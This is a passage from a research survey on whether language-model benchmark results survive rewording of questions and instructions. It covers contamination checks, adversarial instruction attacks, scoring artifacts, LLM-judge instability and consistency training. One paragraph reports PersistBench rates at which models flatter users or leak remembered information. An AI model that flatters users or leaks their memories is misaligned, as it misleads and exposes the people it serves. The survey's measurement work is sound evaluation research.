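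*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examines whether a model's answer follows a picture or what the model would expect from language alone when the two conflict. For three open models, the result was the same across all eight phrasings of a question about color in 81.7% of cases. On average, each rewording gave the same result as the original phrasing 93.9% of the time. If disagreements were independent, all seven rewordings would agree with the original only about 64% of the time, so a minority of pictures must account for many of the disagreements.

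Larger models were not always more consistent. InternVL-26B gave the same answer to a rephrased prompt as to the original 80% of the time on average, compared with 93% for Qwen2-VL-72B. The phrasings "Can you tell me the color of the…" and "Describe the color of the…" hurt InternVL-26B the most.

*OpenView* (2025) tests models, including GPT-5, on what lies outside the frame of a picture, and uses another language model to reword every question. The share of questions for which GPT-5 gave both the right choice and a sound reason barely changed, from 59.74% to 59.57%. The paper doesn't report a flip rate, so many individual answers could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

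### HANS and contrast sets

Part of the improvement on HANS comes from better pretrained models rather than larger ones. DeBERTa-v3-base has only 184 million parameters, and Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned it on MultiNLI, the same data McCoy and colleagues used for BERT. DeBERTa scored 98.5% on the lexical overlap examples, such as those that swap subject and object. BERT's accuracy on these examples was about 58%, assuming it got nearly all the entailments right.

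The other two shortcuts are weaker than before but still present. The best models scored 70.3% on subsequences and 71.2% on constituents, up from roughly 52% and 58%. T5-11B scored higher still, at 97.8% and 79.1%, after fine-tuning on WANLI, a newer entailment collection that the team considered higher in quality. Mistral, when prompted, scored between 54% and 59% on all three shortcuts, not far above guessing.

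Results on contrast sets, in which small edits usually change the right answer, vary by task. The best fine-tuned model classified 95.7% of the edited film reviews correctly, up from 84.2% for BERT in 2020, so the weakness has largely disappeared on that task. On edited yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, the best score was 79.3%, up from 71.1% for RoBERTa. Mistral scored only 52.5% on the edited questions, compared with 83.5% on the ordinary ones.

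### What a high score would show

Some models have trained on the tasks these tests measure. FLAN and T0, two collections used to train models to follow instructions, include Quora pairs and the Wikipedia part of PAWS. A high PAWS score from a model trained on either collection shows that it can learn from labeled examples to classify these pairs, which BERT had already done in 2019. The score does not show that the model would detect a pair with swapped words without that training. XLM-R's errors on PARAPHRASUS suggest that the skill may not carry over to other sentences.

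Training on the task doesn't guarantee success on edited items, either. Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, which had been trained on data from all of the 2020 contrast-set tasks they tried. It got whole contrast sets right more often than the 2020 models on four tasks, including film reviews. On BoolQ and DROP, it had higher ordinary scores but no comparable gain on whole contrast sets.

Test items may also have entered the pretraining data. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, checked for this without access to that data. The order of items in a test file is arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one.

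1. The team took 5,000 items from each dataset and split them into 48 groups.
2. It shuffled each group 768 times and compared the model's probabilities for the published and shuffled orders.
3. It flagged a dataset as contaminated if a preference for the published order at least that strong had a probability below 1/769, or about 0.0013, of arising by chance.

Six of the seven models showed signs of having been trained on PAWS-X. Across all the datasets, 45 of the 49 model-dataset pairs were flagged. Chance alone would produce at least one false flag in about one such study in 16. A table in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) combines these results with earlier ones and lists PAWS-X as contaminated in nine of ten models.

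A flag means that a model has probably seen the file, but not how much of it the model saw or whether it learned the labels. Llama 3.1 8B was flagged, yet the closely related Llama 3 did little better on PAWS-X than it would have by always giving the same answer. Contamination therefore makes a high score hard to interpret, but it isn't a reason to dismiss a low one.

Contamination can distort the result of a rewording test in either direction. If a model has memorized only the original questions, its accuracy will drop on the reworded ones even if it handles new questions consistently. The 2026 paper includes results from a contamination test that looks for this drop by comparing each benchmark with a paraphrased version. If a model has memorized both the original and the reworded questions, the drop will be too small.

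New test items could separate these explanations. For PAWS, researchers would write swapped and reworded sentences after a model's training ended, have people label them, and keep them private until the test was over. They would also need to show that the new items were as hard as the old ones, for example by giving both sets to a 2019 BERT trained only on Quora.

Suppose BERT scores 34% on both sets, while a new model scores 95% on the old pairs and 75% on the new ones. The 20-point gap would probably come from exposure to PAWS or pairs like it. If the new model scored 95% on both, memorized test items could not explain the result, but practice on similar pairs might. To check, the researchers would also need sentences that were not made by PAWS's method of swapping words. Judging by how quickly experts wrote the contrast sets of 2020, writing these sentences would not take long.

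## 2022 to 2026: From rewritten inputs to rewritten prompts

A fine-tuned classifier receives only the text it classifies. A prompted model also receives an instruction, such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", and generates its answer as free text. The full input is [P, x], where P is the instruction and x is the text. Nearly all the older studies reworded x, but a tester can now reword P as well. Developers often use one instruction for thousands of texts, so a poor wording of P can cause many more errors than a poor wording of one text.

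Free-text replies are harder to compare than a sentiment classifier's labels, because a program or a person has to decide whether two replies mean the same thing.

### Flips that the wording did not cause

The usual word-matching F1 score can fall when a model words its answer differently, even if the meaning is the same. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the answers "50 years" and "Fifty years". Suppose a model reads a story and has to say how long a character was away, and the reference answer is "50 years". If the model answers "50 years" to one wording of the question and "Fifty years" to another, its score falls from 1 to 0.5.

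Suppose the second answer is "30 years", which is wrong. The wording may still not be the cause, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. If the model answers correctly 90% of the time under either wording, two runs will differ in correctness 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, even if the wording stays the same. A tester can reduce this noise with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, or measure it by running each wording several times.

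The noise from running the same model repeatedly on the same prompt can be large. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that it accounted for 10.6% of the variance in originality and 33.7% of the variance in fluency.

### Old attacks on new instructions

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, took seven attacks designed for texts, including TextFooler, and applied them to instructions. They first called the benchmark PromptBench, a name that now belongs to a software library described in *PromptBench* (2023). For a dataset of texts x with correct answers y, the attack looks for the change δ to the instruction that maximizes

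Σ L(f([P + δ, x]), y),

where L is the model's loss. TextFooler had originally looked for a separate rewrite of each text. Here, one rewritten instruction has to cause errors across the whole dataset.

The benchmark has 4,788 altered instructions for 13 datasets. The table gives the average share of the original score that the models lost.

| Change to the instruction | Score lost |
|---|---|
| Replace words (BertAttack) | 33% |
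| Replace words (TextFooler) | 31% |
| Translate instructions written in six other languages | 22% |
| Misspell words (TextBugger) | 21% |
| Misspell words (DeepWordBug) | 17% |
| Add a random string of letters and digits | 12% |
| Add a phrase such as "and true is true" | 11% |

Vicuna-13B lost 69% of its score on average and Llama 2 13B lost 51%, compared with 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The comparison favors GPT-4, because Zhu and colleagues tested it with the instructions that had worked best against ChatGPT. Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much. Three worked examples in the prompt reduced the average loss from about a third to 21%.

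These losses probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary rewording. The attacks search for harmful changes, and Zhu and colleagues applied them only to the three best of ten instructions of each type. A top-scoring instruction usually scores well partly by luck, so almost any change would lower its score. At least 85% of participants in a human check found the altered instructions acceptable, a looser standard than having the same meaning.

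### Hundreds of wordings for one task

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) collected paraphrases without trying to mislead any model. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the incorrect versions by hand, which left roughly 200 per task. They tested 16 open models, including versions of Flan-T5, Alpaca and Falcon, on these tasks and another 14 that already had human-written paraphrases. They also ran a smaller study of four OpenAI models.

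Their main question was whether different wordings rank the models in the same order. To measure this, they used Kendall's W. For m instructions and n models, let Rᵢ be the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ the average of these sums. Then

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)).

If three models rank 1, 2, 3 under one instruction and 1, 3, 2 under another, their rank sums are 2, 5 and 5, and W is 0.75. If they rank 3, 2, 1 under the second instruction, every sum is 4 and W is 0. On ten simple language tasks, W was only 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it was 0.63 to 0.87. The model T0pp came first of 11 on one task under one instruction and ninth under another.

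Small changes to a prompt's wording could have large effects, in opposite directions for different models. In a task that asks for a word without a given letter, changing "contain" to "have" cut Falcon-7B's accuracy from 81% to 19% and raised Flan-T5-XXL's from 62% to 88%. The published accuracies for this task are all multiples of 1/26, so the test probably had one item per letter of the alphabet. Even with so few items, Falcon-7B's drop from 21 correct answers to 5 is too large to be due to chance.

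Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different measures for different users. A developer who will write one fixed instruction needs a model's best score, while someone comparing models in general needs the average. For a chatbot whose users write their own instructions, they propose

best × (1 − (best − average)).

Falcon's best score on a rhyming task was 0.74, but its average was 0.17, so its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32.

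### Metamorphic tests and their false alarms

Software-testing researchers mostly kept the instruction fixed and rewrote the input text in many ways. In *METAL* (2023), Hyun, Guo and Babar tested three large language models this way but did not check by hand how many of the apparent failures were real. Cho and colleagues did so in the study discussed earlier, and found that 62% of the failures in their own tests were genuine. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes the software, which is available as a tool.

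The failure rate was 18% across all tests, ranging from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. Rates for individual relations ranged from almost 0% to 80%. The highest rate was for a relation that swaps two entities and expects the opposite relationship, so it doesn't test paraphrase. Paraphrasing the text produced failures in 17% of tests, back-translation in 16% and synonym substitution in 19%.

In about 11% of the tests, the model answered the original text correctly but failed the test, so labels for the original texts would not have revealed these faults. In another 27%, the model passed the test although its original answer was wrong.

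Incorrect rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms. One rewrite, meant to add a plausible spelling mistake, turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" Other false alarms arose when the program compared answers. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related can correctly answer "son" or "successor", but the program counted a switch between them as a failure.

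Even replacing a word with a synonym can be a poor test if the output is a number. Cho and colleagues point out that changing "great" to "superb" can correctly raise a sentiment score.

To check for random variation, they ran all 99,099 failing tests nine more times. Of these tests, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. They concluded that randomness was not a major concern. But the other 38% failed in half the runs or fewer, so a single run is weak evidence about a particular item. Repeating a test also doesn't catch bad rewrites. Of the false alarms caused by a bad rewrite, 46% recurred in all ten runs, presumably because the altered text had a different correct answer.

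### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Some of the largest effects that Mizrahi and colleagues found look like scoring errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 4% when asked which of two words was longer, but 70% when the words were in quotation marks. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 4% suggests that the scoring script rejected many answers because of their form. The researchers scored the BIG-bench tasks by exact matching, which they called strict but fair.

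An ambiguous question may explain another large effect. Text-davinci-002 scored 8% on questions of the form "Which word is a rhyme for A, B or C?", where B and C were the options, and 85% when a colon followed A. With only commas, a reader could take the question as a request for a word that rhymes with any of the three.

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models, including Gemma 2, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 12 versions of each instruction. For multiple-choice questions, the usual scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options and ignores what it would write. This can go wrong if the instruction asks the model to begin with "I have chosen option". They compared this method with an LLM judge, a second language model that checks whether the written answer matches the reference.

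On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the 12 instructions was 0.28 under the usual scoring and 0.005 with the judge. The first two columns below show how closely the rankings of four open models agreed across instructions, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the last column, people scored one model's answers to 50 questions from each test.

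| Test | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Same verdict under all 12 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

Good scoring rules can work as well as a judge. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program recognized equivalent expressions, the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. The judge also reduced the variation for the older Llama 2, so the difference doesn't come from newer models being better.

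Careful scoring therefore removed most of the variation in average accuracy, but not all the changes in individual answers. Over all six tests, people gave the same verdict under every instruction for only 73% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the verdict changed at least once for 48% of the questions. Hua and colleagues take the 73% figure as evidence that the instruction hardly matters, but that is hard to accept for GPQA.

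The dispute resembles the one over synonym attacks, except that the error here is in the scoring rather than the rewrites. In 2020, Morris and colleagues found that many successful synonym attacks had changed the meaning of the text. In both cases, correcting the error removed much, but not all, of the reported effect.

### Judges that depend on their own instructions

An LLM judge is a prompted model, so rewording its instructions can change its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two equivalent instructions for a judge that picks the better of two responses, with 20 trials per question. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both instructions on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions are too few to estimate the rate of agreement reliably, but *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports low agreement between reworded instructions. *JudgeSense*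 (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) provides a benchmark for measuring how much rewording affects a judge's verdicts.

Hua and colleagues used a judge for an easier task, comparing an answer with a reference. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave nearly the same average scores on ARC-Challenge, and across all the tests the judge agreed closely with people. This evidence does not extend to judges that decide which of two essays is better.

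### Changes that remain under careful scoring

*Same Question, Different Answers* addresses the main objections together by using checked paraphrases, greedy decoding and scoring that accepts equivalent answers. It covers 13 models and four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but the worst case, a small Qwen-3 model, had conflicting results on 47.6% of school mathematics problems. On the same problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 94.0% with the original wording to an average of 89.7%, and it had conflicting results on 15% of them.

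Scorers labeled each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4.1's answers received more than one label on 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which matter less to a user than losing a correct answer.

The same team then compared the effect of rewording a question with that of random sampling in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. Answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of the questions right. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test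 of common misconceptions, repeated answers disagreed 6.6% of the time and answers to different wordings 17.2%.

Bad paraphrases cannot explain all of that 10.6-point gap. In the human check, people disagreed with the automatic verification on at most 3.1% of pairs. Even if every disagreement was a bad paraphrase that had passed verification, only about 6% of the comparisons between two paraphrases would include one.

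The main study covers more than 20 models, up to GPT-5.4-Mini. For each question, let A be the share of equivalent wordings that the model answers correctly. The chance that it answers all k randomly chosen wordings correctly is Aᵏ, and the chance that it answers at least one correctly is 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ. Faghih and colleagues estimate the first probability with the same formula as the 2019 consensus score.

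A model with A = 0.5 on every question has the same average as one that is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. With five wordings, the first model gets all five right on 3% of questions and at least one right on 97%. The second scores 50% on both measures.

Real models show a milder version of this. On a test of calling software tools, GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average score, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points better at getting all five wordings right and 6.8 points worse at getting at least one right. Qwen-3 1.7B, the smaller model, might therefore be preferable if a program can check each answer and try again.

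Reasoning before answering doesn't always make a model more consistent across rewordings of a question. With reasoning on, the share of school mathematics problems answered correctly in every wording rose for all six Qwen-3 models. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, that share fell by an average of 10.9 percentage points, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 3.0.

Newer models also show stable averages. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, and compares 50 cases with paraphrases of them. In tests of whether a memory leaked into an unrelated subject, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36% to 34% with paraphrasing, and Gemini 3 Pro's went from 68% to 76%. In a test of flattery, GPT-5.2's rate stayed at 52%. These rates don't show how many individual results changed.

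A deliberate search still finds failures in strong models. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a generator to write paraphrases that mislead a small Qwen model, and some of them also caused errors in GPT-5. Like the older attacks, this result shows that harmful wordings exist but doesn't measure how often users will write them.

Changes in sentence structure can still affect a model's output more than synonyms do. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a language model labeled texts under five versions of an instruction. Using synonyms changed the results by 3.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points, and the version with rearranged clauses differed from the others by 8.4 to 28.1 points.

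### Paraphrases written and checked by models

Large language models now write most of the paraphrases in these tests. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) asks a model for five versions of each question that keep its meaning and avoid negations. Faghih and colleagues use a longer process.

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites the question, with a hint about structure or tone, such as reordering the clauses or sounding casual.
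2. A program discards versions that share more than 80% of their words with the original, measured against the shorter text.
3. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini check whether the remaining versions ask the same thing.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-4.1-mini had both written the paraphrases and checked them, with an entailment model as a second check.

| Paraphrases | Human check |
|---|---|
| Mizrahi and colleagues, simple language tasks, before filtering | 90.0% correct |
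| Mizrahi and colleagues, BIG-bench tasks, before filtering | 84.5% correct |
| *Same Question, Different Answers* | 92–98% agreement |
| Faghih and colleagues | 96.9–98.0% agreement |

The first two rows are validity rates, while the last two show how often people agreed with the automatic checks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the rates compare well with the 78% validity rate of Gan and Ng's 2019 generator.

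A small error rate can matter when a question has many paraphrases. If 3% of paraphrases are wrong, a set of ten has about a 26% chance of including at least one wrong paraphrase. That could inflate the share of questions on which a model seems inconsistent, although a wrong one doesn't always change the result. Average scores are affected much less. Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing the incorrect paraphrases hardly changed the ranking of the models.

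Longer instructions are harder to keep equivalent. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, three language models rated the similarity of the prompts at 79% to 84% on average, while people rated them 76 out of 100 for requiring the same evaluation. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to rank genes using two similar prompts. Some models gave nearly the same list each time they received one prompt, but a very different list when they received the other. The paper acknowledges that the two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the change may have been correct.

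### Training large models to be consistent

*Same Question, Different Answers* tries a remedy that needs no training, in which the model writes several paraphrases of a question before answering it. The share of correct answers on SimpleQA rose for six of seven models. GPT-3.5's share rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. It got a smaller share of the questions it attempted right than before.

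Recent training methods extend the consistency losses and contrastive training of 2018 to 2021. *RoParQ* (2025) fine-tunes small models on paraphrased multiple-choice questions, with reasoning in the training examples, and makes them about as consistent as much larger models. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains models without labeled answers. It also describes a 2024 method that applies contrastive training to instructions and, on reworded instructions outside its training data, raised average accuracy by 2.5% over ordinary instruction training.

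*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) presents a training method for systems that look up documents before answering. Rewording a question can change which documents such a system finds and how it uses them. The method rewards similar answers to paraphrases of the same question. On a dataset left out of training, the trained models were more consistent than the untrained system and about as accurate.

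These results are better than those of the early studies that trained and tested on the same rewriting rules. But a test on unseen instructions and questions may still use kinds of rewording that the model saw in training. A stronger test would be to train models on machine-written paraphrases and test them on human-written ones, as Shah and colleagues did in 2019.
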